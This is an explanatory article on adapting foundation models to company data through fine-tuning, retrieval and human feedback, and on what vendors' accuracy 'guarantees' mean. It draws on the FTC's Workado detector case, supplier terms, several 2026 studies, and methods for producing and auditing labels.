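# Adapting foundation models to company and domain data with labels and human feedback, and what this guarantees about accuracy

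## What adaptation is and what "guarantee" can mean

Adapting a foundation model means changing a general-purpose AI model so that it works better on the tasks of one organisation or field, such as sorting a hospital's referral letters or answering questions about an insurer's policies. Organisations usually do this by training the model further on examples with known right answers, on people's ratings of its outputs, or on scores from automatic graders that apply experts' criteria. Suppliers often make promises about the adapted model's accuracy. How far a customer can rely on such a promise depends on how the accuracy was measured and on what kind of input.

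A 2025 US case concerned that point. The Arizona company Workado sold a tool that classifies text as human-written or AI-generated, mainly to marketers, advertisers and students. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and as trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, disputed both claims. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model, and had never tested it on the marketing copy that its customers submitted. It had taken the model from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, where students in Norway had posted it as part of an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries.

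The model's makers, Sivesind and Winje (2023), reported in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that its accuracy, the share of texts it classified correctly, was 98.2% on academic text. It detected 99.7% of the AI-written abstracts. The FTC found in the students' published results that the best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, and that the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado's figure was therefore close to the model's reported accuracy on academic text, which was not the task its customers had.

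Of the two lower numbers, 74.5% is the accuracy on human and AI texts together, and 53.2% is the accuracy on AI texts alone. The FTC obscured this difference in its April 2025 press release by giving 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and one of its directors called the product "no better than a coin toss". That comparison holds only for AI texts. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8), whereas a coin toss would misclassify about half of them. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will flag AI-written copy, or for a student who fears a false accusation.

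Sivesind and Winje had also trained a version on both kinds of text. It reached an F1 score of 0.997 out of 1 on Wikipedia introductions and 0.829 on research abstracts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that were AI-written and the share of AI-written texts that the model flagged. So the choice of training examples seems to have determined where the detector worked more than any limit of the underlying model did. Neither version had a published result for advertising copy.

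Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, the company may make claims about how well its detection products work only if it already has competent and reliable evidence for them, meaning tests that qualified people ran objectively using methods their profession accepts. It must also keep the test data, a record of how it kept training data out of the test, and its reasons for thinking the test data fit the expected use. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but the agency declined, saying the duty to hold evidence was enough protection.

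### From a foundation model to an adapted one

The Norwegian detector is a small but complete example of adaptation. The students started from RoBERTa, a foundation model for language that Facebook researchers released in 2019. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can use or adapt for many tasks. RoBERTa has about 125 million weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The model turns a text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces an output.

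Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, and it uses broad data. A language model learns to predict either a hidden word or the next word in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible word, and the training procedure then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual word more probable. For models that write text, training minimises the sum, over all positions in the training text, of −log p(next word | the words before it). Nobody has to label the data, because the correct word is already in the text.

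Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Often the data are labelled examples, which pair an input with the output or category that a person or a checked process has marked as correct. For the detector, the students used 20,000 abstracts, each labelled "human" or "AI". The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, except that the weights now change to make the correct label more probable. The result is a new set of numbers, with no list of rules that a buyer could read to find out how the model will treat a product description. The practical way to find out is to run the model on product descriptions and count the errors.

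Adaptation is the wider term because it also includes changes that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as better written instructions or retrieval. Retrieval means finding relevant documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model with the question.

A detector can fail only by choosing the wrong category, but a model that writes text can fail in many more ways. The best known is hallucination, where the output states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about a refund period that appears nowhere in its training data or its documents. The model may well answer "thirty days", which is a likely continuation because many shops allow that long. Pretraining favours probable text, which is often true, but a sentence with the wrong dosage reads as smoothly as one with the right dosage. Fine-tuning changes which outputs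 are probable and can make hallucinations rarer, but it does not add a step that compares each output with the facts.

### Where people come in

People can shape the result when they write labels, when they rate outputs, and when they review outputs in use. Invisible's *Fine-Tuning Service with AWS*, a sales page from a data-services firm that works on Amazon's cloud, describes the first two, which happen before release. The firm's trainers write examples of completed tasks, such as a question with a good answer or a document with a good summary, and the model learns to imitate them. People also rate, rank or compare a model's outputs for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. These judgements are called preference data, and further training on them pushes the model towards the kind of output people preferred.

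Labelling and comparing outputs put different knowledge into the model. Someone who writes a label has to know the right answer. Someone who compares two outputs only has to recognise the better one, which is easier and cheaper, but they will judge an output with an error they cannot spot as if it were correct. Either way, the model can learn people's mistakes. Even correct labels don't guarantee an accurate model. Sivesind and Winje knew which abstracts ChatGPT had produced, so their labels required hardly any human judgement, but their model still missed nearly half of the AI-written text outside its field.

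Review in use happens after release, when a person checks an output before anyone acts on it. For example, a nurse might read a drafted letter, or a lawyer might check a citation. This can stop an individual error, but it does not change the model's weights, so the same error can recur unless someone collects the corrections and trains on them. In some fields the law requires this kind of oversight.

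These methods predate the market for them. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa, the model the Norwegian detector is built on, on raw text from biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews. This improved its results on classification tasks in those fields. Learning from human feedback took its modern form in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. They trained InstructGPT (2022) on example answers and people's rankings of outputs, and ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained the same way.

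### Four meanings of "guarantee"

People use "guarantee" in at least four senses, so a buyer of an adapted model may expect one kind of guarantee and receive another.

The strongest kind is a guarantee of correctness, which means that every output is right. For example, a vendor might promise that its contract-reading model will never misreport a termination date. Training on examples or ratings cannot support such a guarantee for open-ended text. A guarantee is sometimes possible for a narrow property that an ordinary program can check on every output, such as whether the reported date appears somewhere in the contract. That guarantee comes from the checking program and covers only what the program checks, so a date that passes can still be the wrong one.

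A statistical guarantee puts the error rate below a stated figure with a stated confidence. For example, an insurer draws 300 claims at random from all those its model handled last month, and experts find no errors. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The insurer can therefore state with 95% confidence that last month's error rate was below 1%. This guarantee limits the error rate but doesn't identify the errors, and 10,000 claims could still include nearly a hundred wrong decisions. It also applies only to inputs like those in the sample, judged by the same definition of an error. Workado's 98.3% figure didn't meet this condition because it came from a test on other inputs.

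With a process guarantee, a supplier promises that it followed a stated procedure. For example, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement states that an independent auditor has evaluated its security controls and that a customer may request the report once a year. In an adaptation project, the equivalent might be a promise that two specialists labelled every example without seeing each other's answers. Such a promise is useful and easy to verify, but it does not quantify the errors. The Norwegian students followed a sound procedure in one important respect, by keeping their training data out of their tests, but this did not help Workado's customers.

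Finally, a supplier can accept liability, agreeing to pay if something specified goes wrong. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026, the company's duty to indemnify business customers extends to claims that an output infringes someone else's intellectual property. One exception is for customers who had no right to use the files on which they fine-tuned the model. An indemnity doesn't establish how often failures occur, because a supplier could accept liability for a model that errs often and include the expected losses in its price.

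### What suppliers promise about accuracy

Invisible writes on its sales page that its approach "guarantees that models meet user expectations" and ensures they "align perfectly with business needs". Read literally, this comes close to a guarantee of correctness, but the page (copyright notice 2024) gives no accuracy figure, describes no test and does not define the expectations, so it is hard to see what result would count as a breach. Invisible also mentions a statement of work and service-level agreements with each client. A buyer who wants a numerical commitment would have to get it written into those documents.

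The companies that make the models promise far less. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI does not guarantee that its services will meet a customer's "requirements or expectations" or that content will be accurate. The agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate enough for the customer's use. The disclaimer was still in OpenAI's business terms in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), an entry in an archive of companies' terms. OpenAI does warrant that the services will match their documentation in all material respects.

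The same agreement generally excludes lost profits and limits what either side can owe the other to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and loses $1 million because of a wrong answer could normally claim at most $60,000, and only if it showed that OpenAI had broken a term of the agreement. A summary by ConductAtlas gives the same twelve-month cap for the version dated January 2026.

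Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets similar terms for schools. The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, including where human review is appropriate, and must tell its users not to rely on factual statements without independently checking them. An older version of Anthropic's terms for organisations has the same clause.

ConductAtlas counts provisions of this type on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, including Netflix, and lawyers would presumably write them for a very good model too, so these clauses are not evidence that the models are inaccurate. There is also a substantive reason for them. A company that sells one model to many thousands of customers cannot warrant an error rate without knowing what inputs a given customer will send and what that customer will count as an error, and it knows neither.

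Products built for a single field also carry disclaimers. In its current terms, OpenAI warns users of ChatGPT for Financial Services that data and outputs may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated. It tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify the information and not to rely primarily or solely on an output when making decisions about a patient. A hospital, or someone it pays, still has to establish how often the model is wrong on that hospital's cases.

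## Deciding whether to train the model at all

A hospital that knows how often a general model is wrong on the hospital's cases still has to find out why, because different errors need different fixes. Better instructions or better retrieval may fix the same errors as training, sooner and at lower cost. The four main options, from the shallowest change to the deepest, are instructions, retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining.

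### The four options

Improving the instructions changes only the text the model receives with each request. Instructions can specify a format, define the company's terms, describe the tools the model may use and show a few worked examples. Writing them takes staff time, and long instructions make every request slower and more expensive, but an employee can revise them in minutes. They are suited to fixing format errors and to any judgement an expert can put into words.

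Retrieval supplies missing facts by adding documents to the request. The organisation has to build a searchable index and pay for longer requests, but it can update a fact by replacing a document. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents the vendor did not train on. But a search can return the wrong passage, which the model will then quote.

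The right passage can still be in the wrong version. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from Thai court cases and graded the answers from 0 to 10. Where parliament had amended the law since the court's decision, models given today's text scored 0.25 points lower than models given the text in force at the time. Where parliament had repealed the law, so that today's text had no provision to cite, they scored 0.79 points lower. An index for legal disputes therefore has to keep dated copies of old versions.

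Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that it imitates labelled examples. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, recommends it to customers with hundreds to a few thousand good examples who want a particular style or format, more reliable use of tools, or correct handling of many special cases. The tuned model needs shorter instructions. A training run on 1,000 examples costs a few dollars for a small model, according to *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (2026), an essay that argues against most such projects. Preparing data, testing and hosting cost far more. The organisation may also have to repeat the work whenever its data change or a better base model appears.

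Continued pretraining trains the model further on raw text from the field, with the same next-word objective as the original pretraining. Over several passes, the weights change until the model can reproduce the field's terms and facts without looking them up. Teams usually mix in general text to limit forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. They then fine-tune on questions and answers so that the model can use what it has learned. This option suits knowledge and language that are rare in public data, but it works poorly for fast-changing facts because correcting one means training again.

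The cost of training varies enormously. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese company Hitachi trained a large model on the documentation of one software product, using 24 H100 processors for 80 hours. That run would cost about $9,600 at the rental price given in *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*, which is about $5 an hour for each processor. Thomson Reuters puts the cost of its two-year programme at roughly $40 million, according to Lorica (2026) in *What I learned from companies training their own models*.

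### Sorting the errors by cause

The decision should start from the errors a current general model makes before any further training. A team collects real inputs with known correct answers, runs the model on them with careful instructions, and samples perhaps 100 of the wrong outputs. *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?* calls effective fine-tuning impossible without a system for evaluating outputs. A team that decides not to train can still use the same examples to compare instructions.

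Tsunokake and colleagues at Hitachi developed a method that can sort such a sample by cause of error. For each wrong output, an expert adds the facts that the answer requires to the prompt, and the team runs the model again. If the answer is now right, the model lacked the facts. If it is still wrong, the expert also adds the conclusion that follows from those facts. If that corrects the answer, the model probably judged the facts poorly; if it doesn't, the model probably had trouble writing the answer up. For a model that uses tools, the team can check the log to see whether it called the right tool. Outputs vary from run to run, so each trial needs repeating; the Hitachi researchers generated ten answers per question.

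| Cause of error | Typical sign | What to try first | When training may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The answer is right once the prompt contains the facts | Retrieval | Searches keep missing the facts, and the facts seldom change |
| Wrong format | The content is right but the layout or fields are wrong | Instructions, examples, an automatic format check | The instructions have grown too long or costly |
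| Wrong judgement | The answer is wrong even with the right facts | Written criteria, worked cases, a stronger model | Experts agree on cases but cannot state the rule |
| Unknown tools | The model calls no tool, or calls one wrongly | Clearer tool descriptions and examples | The tools are unusual and the errors persist |

Suppose an insurer finds that 55 of 100 errors come from missing facts, 25 from format, 15 from judgement and 5 from tools. Retrieval could remove at most 55 of them. Fine-tuning the model on the company's letter format could remove the 25 format errors, but it wouldn't supply the missing facts about policies. The team can make the cheapest fix for the largest group, run the test again and sort the remaining errors by cause. Training is worth considering if a large group remains, or if the untrained system is accurate enough but too slow or expensive.

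### Where retrieval was not enough

C3 AI, a US business-software company, tested models on code that uses its proprietary Type System, which does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, 11% of the results passed. With agents and tools, which let a model work in several steps and act on what it finds, frontier models reached about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes. Lorica takes these figures from the company, which also designed the test. The rise from 11% to 60% required no change to any weights, which weakens the case for training. Training could still reduce the delay and the roughly 40% of results that still failed.

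The Hitachi experiment separates the causes more clearly. Tsunokake and colleagues took Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and continued its pretraining on 193 documents about JP1, a product for managing IT systems. They mixed in about nine times as much general Japanese text, then fine-tuned the model on 12,305 questions and answers that another model had written from the manuals. They tested it on ten real questions that customer support could not answer and had passed to experts. A language model checked each answer against an expert's checklist. In a trial, its judgments differed from the expert's on 3 of 100 answers.

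The trained model succeeded 39% of the time, the same rate as the untrained model when the researchers gave it the relevant manual passages. Training had therefore solved the problem of recall and helped about as much as a perfect search. When the researchers also supplied the conclusions, the success rate rose markedly but stayed below 100%, which means the model was failing both at reasoning with the facts and at writing up the answer. GPT-4o, a stronger general model at the time, exceeded 90% when given the conclusions. Leaving the general text out of the training mixture slightly improved memorisation of the manuals but made the written answers worse.

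Real searches are imperfect, and in this setting the trained model had a small lead. Experts rated 10 of its answers to 20 support questions as useful, compared with 7 for the untrained model with retrieval and 8 for GPT-4o. A lead of two or three answers in 20 could easily be due to chance. Nine of the trained model's ten useful answers also contained misinformation, and no model produced an answer that support staff could send unchanged.

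A larger test on medical questions also favoured training. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared two small Google models, each with 4 billion weights, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general model, Gemma 3, got 46.4% right, and the medically trained MedGemma got 53.3%. Adding retrieved passages changed these scores to 47.3% and 51.4%, and neither change was statistically significant. Such questions mostly require combining several findings, and a small model may make poor use of extra text, so the result is weak evidence about a large model looking up a dosage. MedGemma had also already been trained, so a clinic could get the gain by downloading it rather than training a model itself.

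### Specialised models against their bases

Google ran the largest trial of a model trained on company material. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained Gemini models on roughly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its code, code reviews, documentation and logs, and then fine-tuned them. In September 2025, Google randomly gave 29,000 developers the standard or the customised version, without telling them which. Over seven working days, the customised version needed 23% fewer iterations per turn on average, and the share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was 17% higher in relative terms.

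Few projects have measures like these of usefulness in real work, though surviving code can still contain faults. The trial also had no arm with improved retrieval, so we can't tell whether a better search of Google's code would have achieved as much.

The team's first attempt seriously damaged the model's coding ability. When they continued training from the finished pretrained model, it scored 36.3% on writing code from plain-language descriptions, against 74.6% for standard Gemini, and 1.3% on competitive programming, against 16.6%. They then started from an earlier stage of Gemini's pretraining and mixed in some of the original data, which raised the scores to 70.3% and 12.0%. Ordinary customers rarely have access to a model's earlier versions or its original training data, although Amazon's Nova Forge service provides intermediate versions of its models.

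The Thai legal benchmark compares models from different suppliers. By 13 November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had run 33 models on 500 unpublished questions. A language model graded the answers using the Thai Bar Council's rubric. Each model answered first without reference material, then with a tool for searching the law, and then with the sections the court had relied on. Nine of the models had extra training on Thai or legal text, and for five of those, the test also included the base model.

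| Base → specialised model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash → GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 3.08 → 2.91 | 4.80 → 5.43 | 5.89 → 6.48 |
| Qwen3.8 27B → OpenThai 2.0 27B | 3.18 → 2.96 | 5.48 → 5.10 | 6.04 → 5.85 |
| Nemotron 3 Super → SEA-LION v4.8 120B | 2.05 → 2.04 | 3.23 → 2.88 | 4.29 → 4.29 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano → SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 1.15 → 1.66 | 1.62 → 2.45 | 2.71 → 3.53 |
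| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni → OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.23 → 1.18 | 1.45 → 0.87 | 2.78 → 1.92 |

Without search, only the smaller SEA-LION model scored higher than its base. With search, two specialised models did better than their bases and three did worse. OpenThai 2.0 Legal never called the search tool, whereas its base called it about three times per question. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal searched more often than its base and applied the law better, but recalled no more of it. This is almost the reverse of Hitachi's result, perhaps because Hitachi trained repeatedly on a small set of manuals and tested on the same product. The other four specialised models had no base that could be tested. Compared with a sibling model, two scored about half a point higher without search and two scored no higher.

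The choice of base model mattered more than the extra training. The best specialised model scored 5.43 with search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general open-weight model, scored 6.39 at about two cents a question, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78, or 7.40 from memory alone. All the models ran with the same prompt. A specialised model might do better with a prompt closer to its training, but the improvement would have to be large to close the gap.

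### Whether training still pays

OpenAI has concluded that few of its customers still need fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. For everyone else, new training jobs end on 6 January 2027. OpenAI told developers by email that it was doing this because newer models follow instructions and formats much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). In 2025 it was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses as "the tailored option".

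The email also mentions falling demand, but that may partly reflect which models customers could fine-tune. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026) pointed out that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models, which were then about a year old.

Existing tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several others. It has since scheduled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day could use the result for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

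A company can avoid such deadlines by training an open-weight model and running it itself, but it then pays for the hardware even when nobody is using it. *You probably don't want to fine-tune* compares renting one H100 for a year, at about $44,000, with using Claude Sonnet 5 for the same work. For a coding assistant, 90% of the tokens are repeated input, which is billed at a discount, so the average price is $0.46 per million tokens (0.90 × $0.20 + 0.09 × $2 + 0.01 × $10). At that price, the rented machine breaks even at about 96 billion tokens a year, or 182,000 a minute, day and night. The break-even point depends heavily on the type of work. With no repeated input, the average price would be $2.08 per million tokens, and the machine would break even at about 40,000 tokens a minute.

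The essay's other main objection is that general models improve while a team is tuning an old one. In late 2025, in its own test, no model with fewer than 35 billion weights could complete a simple coding task in ten attempts. By September 2026, a model with 8 billion weights succeeded eight times out of ten.

Other suppliers have kept the service. Microsoft offers training on examples, on preferences and on graders' scores. According to Sawers, businesses could still tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's in May 2026. Lorica describes companies, including Thomson Reuters, ByteDance and Cisco, that go further and continue the pretraining of existing models. C3 AI has repeated its training through five generations as better open models appeared, so it evidently finds the repeated cost acceptable. However, Lorica chose companies that train, so the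 list doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI, also described a split market, in which a few firms with their own machine-learning teams train more than ever and everyone else works on prompts, tools and tests. The evidence fits that division. Training makes most sense for an organisation with a lot of private material, steady high volume and staff who can repeat the work for each new base model. Even such an organisation can use other models for some tasks. Thomson Reuters' own model handles only 5 to 10% of the AI workload in its legal assistant, CoCounsel, mostly reviewing large sets of contracts, and other firms' models handle much of the rest.

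## Making the labels

If some of an organisation's labels are wrong, a model can learn the mistakes in training or score well on a test by repeating them.

RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned office documents in 16 categories, is an extreme case. Researchers have used it since 2015 to train and test models that sort documents, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven students and a project lead checked every document over about two years. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, mostly because nobody had published definitions of the categories. In the "letter" category, 31% of the labels were wrong, and most of the documents that the team could move to another category were memos.

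### From raw inputs to finished labels

Labeling starts with choosing inputs, and the best basis is a random sample of what the model will really receive, including bad scans and half-finished questions. But a random sample may contain too few rare cases. If one insurance claim in 200 involves a fatal accident, a sample of 1,000 claims will contain about five, which is too few to learn from or to test on. The team should draw extra claims of that type and record how much more often it drew them, so that it can still calculate overall accuracy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that builds automatic evaluators, combines three sources: real people's questions with little editing, experts' questions about situations that users rarely raise, and machine-written questions to fill the gaps. The team should also set aside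 its test set now, before anyone trains or tunes anything.

Someone then has to decide how much text each label covers. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team chose to label whole exchanges because this raised agreement among labellers, but it meant that a remark a lawyer repeated three times counted only once. A company labelling emails has a similar choice between single messages and whole threads.

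The guidelines should define every category and settle the borderline cases. Larson and Leach found that scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" documents in RVL-CDIP and 3.8% of the "invoice" documents, and ruled that cheques are budget documents. They kept revising the rules as new cases turned up.

How a question is asked can matter as much as the definitions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. When they asked this as one question in a pilot, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the next pilot, they asked two yes-or-no questions instead, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement was then 0.49 on a similar scale.

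General labellers are enough when a careful reader with good guidelines can find the answer. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight German speakers online and kept six after a qualification test. A specialist then relabelled 120 comments without seeing the first labels, and agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them. A company can run the same check before it pays specialists to label everything. If only specialists can do the task, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends checking whether they agree when they work independently with only the information the model will have. If they don't, the task probably needs rewording.

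Labelling everything twice is expensive, so teams usually do it for part of the data. Hakimi and colleagues collected three or six labels for each of the 1,200 comments they used for development and testing, and one label for each of 3,800 training comments. This division is sensible because errors in the test set affect every later decision. The second labeller should not see the first label. In an experiment described in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people reviewed translation errors that had already been marked, including some fake ones. Reviewers removed most of the fakes, but a minority often accepted them. Reviewing existing labels did improve them, so it is a useful extra step, but it can't show how often people agree when they label independently.

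When two labellers disagree, a senior colleague usually decides. At the labelling company Surge AI, one expert drafts the material, a second reviews it, and a senior reviewer rules on disputes (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*). Goldfarb and colleagues also look for patterns in the disputes and rewrite any criterion that people keep disagreeing about. Labels made under the old wording then need rechecking.

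The last step is an audit, in which a senior person checks a random sample of the finished labels. The sample must include labels that nobody disputed, because two people who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong label. The sample need not be enormous. Larson and a different group of colleagues had earlier checked 16,000 RVL-CDIP training documents and estimated an error rate of 9.8%, close to the 10.5% that the full review found for the same part of the collection.

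### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people check the same 100 outputs and agree on 90 of them. If each marks 80% of outputs "correct", they would often agree even if they marked them at random. Both would say "correct" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "incorrect" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the labellers covered:

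κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is rare. If two people each mark 95% of outputs "correct", their expected agreement is 0.905, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of −0.05. With these figures, they never mark the same output as faulty. A company labelling outputs to find the faulty ones would learn nothing from the 90% agreement.

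Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and ordered scales. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Larson and Leach report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on 1,500 documents, which by a common convention is "substantial" agreement. Harvey and colleagues point out that there is no accepted threshold for good enough agreement. Small samples also give rough estimates, so with 200 double-labelled items and 90% observed agreement, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

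None of these statistics measures whether the labels are right. If two people choose between two categories, make independent errors, and are each right with probability *q*, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². In that case, 90% agreement means that each is right about 94.7% of the time. But if both misread the guidelines in the same way, they can agree just as often and be right much less often.

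Another check that takes little effort is to give labellers some of their own items again a few weeks later. A labeller who contradicts their earlier answers may be tired or guessing, while one who consistently differs from colleagues is probably applying a different standard. Few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers that found 56 reporting such a check.

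### Careless errors and real disagreement

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of bad labels, which need different remedies. The examples here are illustrative.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired labeller marks a refused claim as paid | Give feedback, retrain or replace the labeller |
| Ambiguous instructions | The guidelines don't say whether a partial refund is a refund | Rewrite the guidelines and relabel |
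| Missing information | The scan cuts off the date | Find the full document or drop the example |
| Subjectivity | Two people differ on whether a reply is polite enough | State the standard or split the question |
| Wrong labeller | An AI model supplies an "opinion" that should come from a person | Screen labellers and remove their work |

Most disagreement between labellers may have causes other than carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs. Labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet managers often treat every disagreement as carelessness, and some refuse to pay the labellers involved.

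Professionals can also disagree widely. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to mental-health messages. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a written description of every score. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the quality. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicide than on those about attention disorders.

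The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. When rating whether answers made the limits of AI clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter rater gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter rater explained that they gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

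Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values, and that an average of the two scores represents neither view. They are right about the average, but an organisation can settle this point by deciding whether its assistant must say it is an AI and writing the decision into the guidelines. The study also had only three raters, and their scores were bunched together, which tends to lower the ICC. It is good evidence that qualified people can disagree systematically, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

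Results differed in a much larger set of judgements from HealthBench, a test of medical AI in which doctors decided whether an answer met a specific criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, but that consistent differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no question about a single criterion leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point score for empathy. But experts can still disagree on narrow questions. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked individual claims in AI news answers reached an alpha of only 0.39, mostly because they differed on how strictly to apply the standard.

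Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the medical question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty did not raise them. Adding the missing details to an example may therefore help more than retraining the labellers, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

Some disagreement will still remain. Goldfarb and colleagues send these cases to a larger group of experts and take a majority vote if that group is still divided. Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep the separate judgements. A team can do both by storing every individual label along with the final one, which lets it check later whether the model's errors are mainly on cases where the experts disagreed.

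### How label errors distort a score

Suppose a model chooses between two categories and is right with probability *a*, and the label it is checked against is right with probability *q*. The model and the label match if both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong category. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

A model that is right 95% of the time, checked against labels that are right 92% of the time, scores 0.874 + 0.004, or 87.8%. A perfect model would score only 92%. Label errors also shrink the differences between models. A second model that is right 97% of the time would score 89.5%, so its two-point lead would measure as 1.7 points. A team that knows the label accuracy *q* from its audit can calculate a model's true accuracy *a* from its measured accuracy *m* as *a* = (*m* − 1 + *q*) / (2*q* − 1).

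That correction fails if the model's errors and the label errors are not independent, and often they aren't. Inputs that confuse people can confuse models too, and a model trained on faulty labels learns the same faults. Suppose again that the model is right on 95% of items and the labels on 92%, but that all the model's errors fall on items with wrong labels. If there are only two categories, the model matches the label on every item it gets wrong and loses points only on the 3% of items where it is right and the label is wrong, so it scores 97%. With two categories, the score is higher than the model's true accuracy whenever the model repeats more than half of the label errors.

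Something like this must have happened with the 98.8% score on RVL-CDIP. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong and the model's answer differs from the label on only 1.2% of documents, the model repeats the wrong label on at least 9.3%. About half of the wrong labels are on documents that fit none of the 16 categories, so no answer could be right. Another 3.8% of all documents belong in a different category from the one on their label, and the model must have put at least two-thirds of those in the wrong category.

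### Error rates in well-known test sets

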